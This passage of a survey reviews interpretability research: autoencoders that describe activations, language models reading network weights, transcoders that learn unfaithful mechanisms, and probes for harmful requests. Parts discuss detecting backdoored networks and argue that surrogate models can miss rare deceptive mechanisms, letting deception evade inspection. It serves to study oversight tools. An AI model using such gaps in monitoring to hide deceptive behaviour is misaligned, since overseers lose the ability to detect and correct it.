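Some descriptions led to discoveries that people could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

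In another test, Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which suggests that the description had captured something that affects the output.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the training objective does not force descriptions to be faithful.

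*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supports this criticism. One of its autoencoders read activations from 12 consecutive tokens and explained about 0.8 of the variance in the last token's activations. A reconstructor given the text of those tokens instead of a description explained 0.64, so a description could get most of its score by quoting the input. Longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions worse at naming a plausible method behind the answer to a maths problem.

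Bazzani and Mossing also found that the result of comparing a reader with the text alone depends on which model reads the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about writers, such as their native language. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, which suggests that the activations contained knowledge the model could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone.

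The evidence is worse for prediction. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which several methods for reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Reading raw weights

A network's activations come from a single input, but its weights determine what it does on every input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to simulate transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first had it compute a whole block of the small network in one pass, and its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent. The language model had found a shortcut, since a classifier that ignored the block's weights and used only the incoming activations would score the same. The shortcut works because the residual stream carries those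 activations past the block.

Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the language model only multiplied by each table of weights, in five separate passes, and ordinary code did the rest. The language model had learned to use the weights, but the researchers had to supply the order of the steps.

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave the weights of neural networks to a general-purpose DeepSeek model that had no tools and no special training for the task. Each network had 1,218 weights and played a game of many rounds, with two possible actions in each. The model had to predict the network's action at the start of the game and after every possible sequence of one, two or three opponent actions, 15 responses in all. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies, whereas random guessing would do so about once in 33,000 tries.

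A reader who recognised tit for tat from a few weights could fill in all fifteen answers without doing any of the arithmetic. This was a risk because a compiler had written many of the networks in a regular pattern, so Crayton obfuscated some of them by reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons and adding spare ones, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The model got 13 of 15 replies right on obfuscated networks. Both wrong replies gave the correct list of actions, but shifted by one place.

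Obfuscation hides the compiler's pattern, but the strategy may still be famous. Shuffling the weights also destroys the strategy, so the network still responds to every sequence but no longer follows a plan that anyone could recall. The model got all six replies about shuffled networks right, which is good evidence that it worked out the answers from the weights. Some of these cases may have been easy, though, because a shuffled network might play the same action every time.

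Working out fifteen responses is much the same as running the network, and the model used thousands of tokens of reasoning to do what a computer does almost instantly. Recovering the network's strategy is closer to explaining the network. In another task, the model wrote the strategy as a small finite automaton, and in 62 of 66 replies the automaton agreed with the network on every opponent sequence of up to ten rounds. But the model was bad at finding faults. When Crayton altered one of a network's outputs by changing two weights, the model repaired the network in only 4 of 18 replies.

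### Guessing what a network learned from

Another study from November 2026 had quite different results. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 in each, and asked what kind of images they had learned from. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal, Claude named the dataset with at least 90 per cent confidence.

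Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs, giving the vehicles numbers that normally belong to animals. Claude identified those four outputs as a group but still gave them the names that usually go with their numbers, reading "automobile" and "truck" as "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. Claude also misread a satellite image classifier that was 99.57 per cent accurate, describing its training data as animal photographs and naming the output for trees "frog".

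Ahmed's tests do not contradict Crayton's results, because Ahmed ran most of them only once and never asked Claude to calculate a network's output. Ahmed's networks were also about 100 times larger than Crayton's, and the question was harder to answer from weights. A network's weights determine its response to every image but do not include names for its outputs. Getting from "this output responds to green" to "trees" requires outside knowledge, and Claude used what it knew about a famous dataset.

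*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found the same split in a single experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 analysed the middle layers of three small language models. It could use calculation tools but was not allowed to run the models. In all 15 runs, it correctly included the attention head that continues repeated text, but it also answered that the training text was English, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters.

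### Checking an explainer that nobody can inspect

Reordering a network's hidden neurons is a common control, but it does not rule out that a language model is guessing the network's task. Kundu trained networks for four standard control tasks and padded them all to the same dimensions, which happened to be those of LunarLander, a task about landing a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 replies, guessing from the dimensions, which reordering does not change. It was right every time about the real LunarLander network, including both times that Kundu had reordered the hidden neurons.

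A control can distinguish reading a network from guessing only if the two would lead to different answers. Ahmed's renumbered outputs meet this condition, as do the fragments with the same words but different activations. Shuffling a network meets it only if there is still a right answer to find. Crayton's shuffled networks had one because their responses could be computed exactly. When Ahmed shuffled a classifier's weights, no right answer remained, so only Claude's confidence could be expected to change. It fell from 90 to 45 per cent, while Claude's answer remained CIFAR-10.

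The explainer's account of its own reasoning cannot replace such controls. Kundu could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and Ahmed had to rely partly on Claude's reports of which layers it had examined. Claude's confidence was not much help either, since it was 70 per cent sure about the animal photographs. The explainer is also a far larger network than the one it explains, so working out how it reached an answer is harder than the original problem.

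How a language model reaches its predictions about a network matters little when people can check them. Running the network shows whether the fifteen responses that the DeepSeek model worked out are right. The method matters more when people want to know whether a network has a hidden fault that no known input triggers. Kabra and colleagues trained a second oracle to look for signs of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Its training included no backdoored networks, yet it flagged 94 per cent of networks with one type of backdoor, at a setting that also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in 100 had such a backdoor, the oracle would flag about 2,070 of every 10,000 networks, and only 94 of those would have one. People would need another method to identify those 94.

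## Whether a surrogate that matches a network also works as it does

Networks trained on the same examples may reach the same answers in different ways. The best-known case is modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found that their network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports other networks that seemed to use a different one.

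### The clock and the pizza

The pizza algorithm also places each number on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With w = 2πk/P, where k is the frequency and P the modulus, it works as follows:

1. Average the points for a and b. The result lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at an angle of w(a + b)/2. All pairs with the same sum modulo P fall on the same line, though some fall on opposite sides of the centre.
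2. Double the angle. This turns both halves of the line to the same direction, w(a + b).
3. Give each possible answer c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), and pick the highest.

The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the points for 3 and 5 are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), and their average is (−0.56, −0.27). The network can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This gives 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29 for the new horizontal position. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.38 for the vertical position. The point (0.29, 0.38) lies at an angle of about 53 degrees, and the nearest number on the circle is the correct answer, 1, at 51.4 degrees.

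Both algorithms answer correctly, but their scores for the correct answer differ. These are the scores for four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm's scores shrink when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. A little noise could change the answer for such pairs, so the network combines several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent.

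Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart in two networks trained with P = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. On a scale where 1 means that the gap between the two numbers has no effect on the correct answer's score, the ordinary network measured 0.85 and the constant-attention network 0.17. When they isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores. The clock formula accounted for 75 per cent, so someone who didn't know about the pizza algorithm might have concluded that the clock partly explained the network.

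The clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the mixture of ordinary and constant attention in their networks and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. Networks on both sides of the switch were perfectly accurate on pairs held out of training. Many other networks did not arrange the numbers in circles, and nobody has explained those as fully.

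### Whether these are really two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this account. They examined the inputs to the neurons, one frequency at a time, in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the clock network, these inputs should have formed a circle, because the angles would already have been added. Instead, the inputs in both networks formed the filled disc that comes from averaging two points. Hundreds of further networks gave nearly the same result for both types of attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

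A network that received its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, did learn a different shape. It kept both angles separate, which gives a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same general solution because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

This also casts doubt on the middle step of Nanda and colleagues' explanation, since they used ordinary attention. But a shared disc does not fully explain why the two published networks scored 0.85 and 0.17 on the same scale. The networks may represent the numbers the same way at one stage and still use them differently later.

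The answer also depends on how much detail counts as part of the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and together they identify it. The Chinese remainder theorem works like this with exact remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The two algorithms are the same at this level of detail but differ in their individual scores, which are needed to work out which sums are most vulnerable to noise.

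Comparing the networks' answers could not have shown whether they use the same method, because all the networks answer correctly. Similarly, ARC's hand-built 22-neuron network does the same task as the trained one but uses a different method.

### A transcoder that memorises

Transcoders have to match the output of each layer of a network as well as its final answers. In 2025, Olah showed that they can still learn a different mechanism from the network's. His example network computes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two ReLUs for each: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When trained on random lists that were mostly zeros, a transcoder learned almost exactly these units.

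Olah then replaced 5 per cent of the training inputs with a single list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now developed a feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature outputs p. A list with only one or two of the three 1s gives zero. The original network has no such unit and processes p like any other list.

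The transcoder learns this feature because it reduces the sparsity penalty. The network's own method needs three active units for p, while the transcoder needs only the memorising feature. This reduces the number of active features by two every time p appears, or by 0.1 per input on average if p makes up 5 per cent of the data. The benefit of memorising is this average reduction multiplied by the strength of the penalty. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such features form.

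The saving is real only if the ordinary features for the first three positions stay silent on p. Olah's transcoder changed their weights to achieve this. Suppose the first of them becomes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the other two change in the same way. For lists without negative numbers, the results look like this:

| First three inputs | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
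| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.44, 0.12, 0 |

These made-up weights exaggerate the error, but they show why a fidelity score might not reveal it. The transcoder is exactly right on p, which is common, and on lists with one nonzero number. It is wrong when two of the first three numbers are nonzero, which is rare if most numbers are zero.

Real training text also contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. A feature that recognises one of them might reflect something the language model has memorised, or something only the transcoder has memorised.

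### Matching derivatives

A small change to the input reveals the memorising feature even on p itself. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 because the memorising feature raises all three together.

The Jacobian is the table of all such sensitivities, with one entry for how fast each output changes with each input. For a ReLU layer, it depends on the products of incoming and outgoing weights, so reordering the neurons or rescaling their weights does not change it. That makes it a better basis for comparison than the weights. Olah therefore suggests penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training:

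‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between all their entries. In the example, each of the network's first three outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the transcoder's depends on all three inputs. Six entries are therefore wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, so computing both tables in full would cost too much. A cheaper method disturbs both layers in one random direction v and compares the effects:

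‖J_network v − J_transcoder v‖²

If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, the average of this equals the full penalty. In the example, two of the eight possible directions give 12 and the other six give 4, for an average of 6. Training can therefore use a new random direction each time and never needs the full tables.

When Olah added this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though the features for the first three positions stayed slightly distorted. He presents the result as preliminary and expects two difficulties. One is that training could exploit features that are barely active but have very large weights, since these can change the transcoder's Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features reduces this problem.

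The other difficulty is superposition. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, its Jacobian also reflects the other features those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that separates the features should leave out this interference, so its Jacobian should not match the network's perfectly. It is therefore hard to say how close the match should be.

### Derivatives in real language models

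Measurements on language models show a poor match. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a layer in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. A value of 1 would mean that the two Jacobians have the same pattern.

Nearly all of this agreement came from features that copy a single neuron of the original layer. These features alone matched the layer as well as the whole transcoder did, while the rest reached only about 0.05. In the later layers, keeping only the most active neurons gave an equal or better match.

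Most of the features also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with a million features each shared only about 22,000, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. A feature that disappears when someone repeats the training is unlikely to be a distinct part of the network's mechanism.

Their study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and 87 transcoder features write to the same part of the model's activity. Removing the 63 features that closely match those neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as products of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent, far more than the two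 separate effects combined. The 24 features must therefore carry some information about the sum, even if redundantly.

One would expect a low match between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's if many transcoder features reproduce the layer's output through a different computation. But these results do not show that transcoder features are mostly meaningless. Many respond to specific things that no single neuron picks out, such as a particular two-word phrase. Superposition would also keep even a good transcoder's Jacobian from matching exactly, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how the features respond to larger interventions.

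### A two-step calculation in one step

A cross-layer transcoder can depart further from the network because its features can write to later layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the network takes two steps:

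1. The first layer compares the members of each pair. Its four neurons are e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d.
2. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

On (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, e and g are both 1, so the second layer gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. On (1, −1, 1, 1), only e is 1, and the second layer gives 0.

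The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of the eight detect the four inputs for which the answer is true and write the result directly to the second layer's output. The other four detect pairs whose members are equal.

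This is a lookup table, and one can write a simple version by hand. The unit ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) gives 4 − 3 = 1 on (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three similar units do the same for the other three true cases, and the four outputs always sum to the right answer without any unit using another's result.

Cutting the connection between the original network's layers destroys the answer, so the network does depend on its intermediate step. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, trained on the same data, preserved this step. The second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, although the original inputs were still available to them.

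### Why extra decoders are nearly free

A sparsity penalty may not discourage lookup tables, even though they usually need more units than a calculation in steps. The penalty applies to active features, and a cross-layer feature that is already active can write to another layer with little extra penalty.

The penalty uses the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, concatenating N decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N. A feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a length of 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9.

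The tanh function in Ameisen and colleagues' penalty makes the difference larger still. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the number inside the tanh is 2, which gives a penalty of 0.964. A second decoder of the same length raises that number to 2√2, or 2.83, and the penalty to 0.993. The second decoder therefore adds only about 0.03 to the penalty, whereas a new feature in the next layer would add another 0.964. In transcoders that instead fix the number of active features, extra decoders add no penalty.

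The researchers suggest penalizing each feature by the sum of its decoders' lengths, so that nine decoders incur the same penalty as nine features. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried a version of it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across the layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow shorter jumps.

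### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the mechanism of a whole language model, so researchers can look only for indirect signs that a surrogate skips steps. If early features replace computation that the network does in later layers, more features should be active early on. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

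Researchers measured how much the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B contributed to the model's most likely next word. With separate transcoders, the running total grew steadily from layer to layer. With a cross-layer transcoder, almost all of the contribution came from the first two layers. The study's text gives the number of prompts as 60, divided equally between memorised passages, prompts written for the purpose and sentences from the internet, but the graph's caption says 45.

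Skipped steps would produce both results, but so could cross-layer transcoders working as intended. They are meant to replace repeated copies of a feature with one early feature, which would also move activity towards the first layers. Different research groups also trained the two Gemma transcoders, so some of the difference may come from their training methods.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This could be another sign that such features do not follow the model's computation. However, a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

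### Two accounts of a software licence

A case study of the MIT licence, a standard text in many software projects, shows that the choice of transcoder can change the explanation. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 1.

In the separate transcoders, two groups of features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs when the text is a list of such verbs. On this account, the network uses ordinary grammar to predict a present-tense verb and memory of the licence to predict the specific word. The cross-layer transcoder has no equivalent of the verb features. Its "sell" features get most of their input from first- and second-layer features that respond to individual words or are active almost everywhere, so the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

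When the researchers tested the verb features on other text, the features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without such lists. Moderately reversing the features in the model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence also made the model favour forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

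This supports the account that includes grammar, since features that worked only through memory of the MIT licence should not affect an invented one. It does not prove that account, because the intervention shows that the features can control verb forms but not how much the model relies on them to complete the real licence. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder might be right and that the separate transcoders might have added a step.

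The two accounts also lead to different predictions about a reworded licence. A model that uses general grammar should handle it sensibly, while one that uses a lookup table might fail as soon as the wording changes.

### Matching every layer as a safeguard

Olah argues that transcoders have little room to diverge from the network because they have to reproduce the output of every layer. Similarly, there are many ways to sort a list, but two sorting programs that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same program. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that this requirement, together with varied training data, keeps their transcoder close to the model's mechanism, but they say this is not guaranteed.

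This defence works better for separate transcoders than for cross-layer ones. Each separate transcoder has to calculate its layer's output from what is available at that layer. It can still use the wrong method within the layer, as in Olah's example, but it cannot do a later layer's work in advance. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network matched every layer's output on every input but still skipped a step, because it could match a layer's output without using the previous layer's result.

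Researchers can test for skipped steps by cutting connections between layers in the original model. If several layers only strengthen the same feature, cutting the connection between two of them should leave the behaviour mostly intact. If a later layer depends on an earlier layer's result, as in the XOR network, the cut should break the behaviour.

### Whether it matters

In a discussion of the cross-layer study, one reader argued that a different mechanism is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader wrote that the toy example would be more convincing if it included an input for which the transcoder and the network give different outputs.

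The hand-written lookup table shows that this can be harder than it seems. The table agrees with the network whenever a, b, c and d all lie between −1 and 1, not just on the 16 original inputs. Outside that range, the two can disagree. On (2, −1, 1, 1), the network gives 1, because e alone is large enough to activate the second layer, while the table gives 0. But if the inputs always stay between −1 and 1, the outputs will never differ.

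The researchers agreed that testing unfamiliar inputs would be useful, but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught at school. Comparing their outputs would not distinguish them, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters, given that a single layer could do the whole task. The researchers answered that it does because a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original model took two steps.

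A surrogate that matches a network's outputs seems sufficient for somebody who only wants to know the network's answers, but not for somebody who wants to change the network. Suppose we disable e in the XOR network on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The second layer now receives only the 1 from g, so the output falls from 1 to 0. The lookup table's answer depends only on the inputs, so anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the output to stay at 1, even though the table matches the intact network on all 16 inputs.

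## Whether a surrogate can be trusted on inputs it was not fitted to

People most need a surrogate's predictions for inputs that nobody has tried, but its past fidelity is the weakest guide for those inputs. For example, the rule y = x₁ matches the network that outputs the larger of two numbers whenever x₁ is larger, but fails when x₂ is larger. Researchers have found milder versions of this failure in simplified transformers, sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

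### Simplified transformers that match brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of brackets such as "([]{})". The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the latest bracket that is still open. The trained networks seemed to do this in two steps, with the first layer computing the nesting depth at each position and the second attending to the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

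The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- Projection keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most, measured on 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering sorts the queries and keys from those strings into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token. It does not depend on any data.

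Friedman and colleagues compared simplified networks, which serve as surrogates, with the originals on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, on new arrangements, and on strings nested up to 20 deep. The originals were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75 per cent accurate on the deeper strings.

The projected network, which kept only 4 of the 32 directions, gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering produced a similar gap, so anyone who relied on these surrogates would have underestimated how well the network generalises. The surrogate with one-hot attention matched the original except on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so it would have led to a slight overestimate.

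Part of the gap arose because the familiar test strings were short, with at most 30 brackets, so they were easier. Almost every long string has its own arrangement of brackets, so fresh strings drawn in the same way as the training data gave nearly the same results as long strings with new arrangements. The surrogates therefore failed on some ordinary inputs too. The deeper strings are a better test of unfamiliar inputs. At depths 11 and 12, a projection with eight directions failed on some strings that the original model handled correctly.

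### How a simpler network can generalise worse

Simplifying a network by projection keeps whatever varies most in the sample, but can discard smaller variations that are crucial on harder inputs. The simplified network may therefore generalise no better than the original, even though it has less room for memorised detail.

Suppose a network stores a bracket's depth as two numbers. One is 1 for odd depths and −1 for even depths, and the other is a tenth of the depth. If half the brackets in a sample are at depth 1 and half at depth 2, the first number accounts for 99.75 per cent of the variation, so a simplification may well drop the second. The simplified network then looks for the latest opening bracket whose depth is odd or even, as required:

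| String so far | Current depth | Original closes with | Simplified version closes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( [ ] | 1 | ) | ) |
| ( [ ] { } | 1 | ) | ) |
| ( [ { } ] | 1 | ) | } |

The simplified version is right on every string nested at most two deep. It can no longer distinguish depth 3 from depth 1, so in the last row it picks the curly bracket, which is at depth 3. Friedman and colleagues found something similar in their networks. Odd and even depths were easy to tell apart in the queries and keys, and the simplified networks tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one.

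Fitting the surrogate to more varied strings might help, but a feature can matter a lot and still account for little of the variation.

One-hot attention can do better than the original because it ignores every token except the one with the most attention. If the correct round bracket gets 40 per cent of the attention and two square brackets get 30 per cent each, the original may favour a square bracket because the two together get 60 per cent, while the one-hot version picks the round one.

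### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the transformers on Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not noticeably lower on more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

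The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. In an extreme case, the researchers kept 16 of one head's 64 directions. Among characters in these words that the original network predicted correctly, the altered network agreed with it on 75 per cent in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. The head seems to be an induction head, which helps continue repeated text. Copying a word requires attention to exactly the right place, so lost detail probably affects copying more than predicting a space.

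### Probes for harmful requests

Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be concepts that the network itself uses, so they might be expected to carry over to new inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025).

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect whether a user of the chat model Gemma 2 9B intended harm. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, while a sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder features. The researchers trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

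The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

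Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. The information lost in reconstruction lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. The bracket networks showed the same pattern.

The experiment covers one concept in one model, and the cause of its result is unclear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed some of the relevant ones. Its features may also capture misleading clues as readily as real ones. The researchers did use one feature to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which was one such clue. Removing this difference probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's value.

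*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders perform poorly on unfamiliar data because their training rewards shortcuts. Masking part of the data during training improved sparse probes, but the autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately.

### Transcoders on shifted text

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested transcoders on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages newer than the model's training data, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. They argue that a change in the kind of text rotates the main directions of the model's activity, so the transcoder's decoder vectors no longer line up with them.

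Suppose the activity lies along (1, 0) on familiar text and along (0.6, 0.8) on new text. A decoder that can write only along (1, 0) gets no closer to (0.6, 0.8) than (0.6, 0), and loses 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the squared length. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_decoder‖,

where each Π is the table that projects activity onto one set of directions. They prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of Δ². In the example, Δ² is 1.28 and the loss is exactly half of that.

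Their remedy rotates and refits the decoder, using about 2,000 activations from the new text, and leaves the encoder alone. The same features are active as before but write in different directions. For GPT-2 small, replacing the real activations with the transcoder's estimates changed the model's loss by these amounts:

| Text | Original transcoder | Refitted transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Newer web pages | 0.028 | 0.017 |
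| Financial filings | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Prompts that invite falsehoods | 0.047 | 0.001 |

The refit also changed what the features appeared to do. On a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", three selected features together favoured unrelated words before the refit and nationalities after it.

For the larger model Pythia-1.4B, however, the refit removed only 3 to 23 per cent of the error, so rotation may be a small part of the problem. These comparisons also use only unfamiliar text, so they show how much error a refit can remove, which is not necessarily how much the change of text caused. Refitting also requires activations from the new kind of text, so it cannot prepare a transcoder for inputs nobody has collected.

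*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that a fitted rule carries over to new data if the rule and the true function both depend on only a few features and those features are distributed as before, even if everything else about the data changes. For a surrogate, the true function is the network. The network depends on x₂ as well as x₁, so the guarantee for the rule y = x₁ fails when x₂ starts to exceed x₁. To apply this result to a language model, researchers would need to know which features the model relies on, which is usually what they are using the surrogate to find out.

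### When a circuit is missing from the surrogate

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues argue that searching a surrogate for circuits that produce deception and finding none does not show that the original network is safe, because the network can contain a mechanism that has no counterpart in the surrogate.

A surrogate is especially likely to miss rare behaviour. If a network deceives on one input in a million, a surrogate that never deceives can still match it on 99.9999 per cent of inputs, and training barely penalises it for missing the exception. Researchers can test a circuit they find in the surrogate by intervening on the original network, but when the surrogate lacks a circuit, they have no candidate to test.

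*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) draws the kind of inference that Barez and colleagues warn against. It finds no "extractive" circuits in the replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it rules out poor transcoders as the reason because the two models chose the same next token 98.7 per cent of the time. This agreement is much higher than the 50 per cent for Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, and it makes a gross failure unlikely. But two models can produce the same outputs by different methods, so the original could still contain a circuit that the transcoders replaced with another method.

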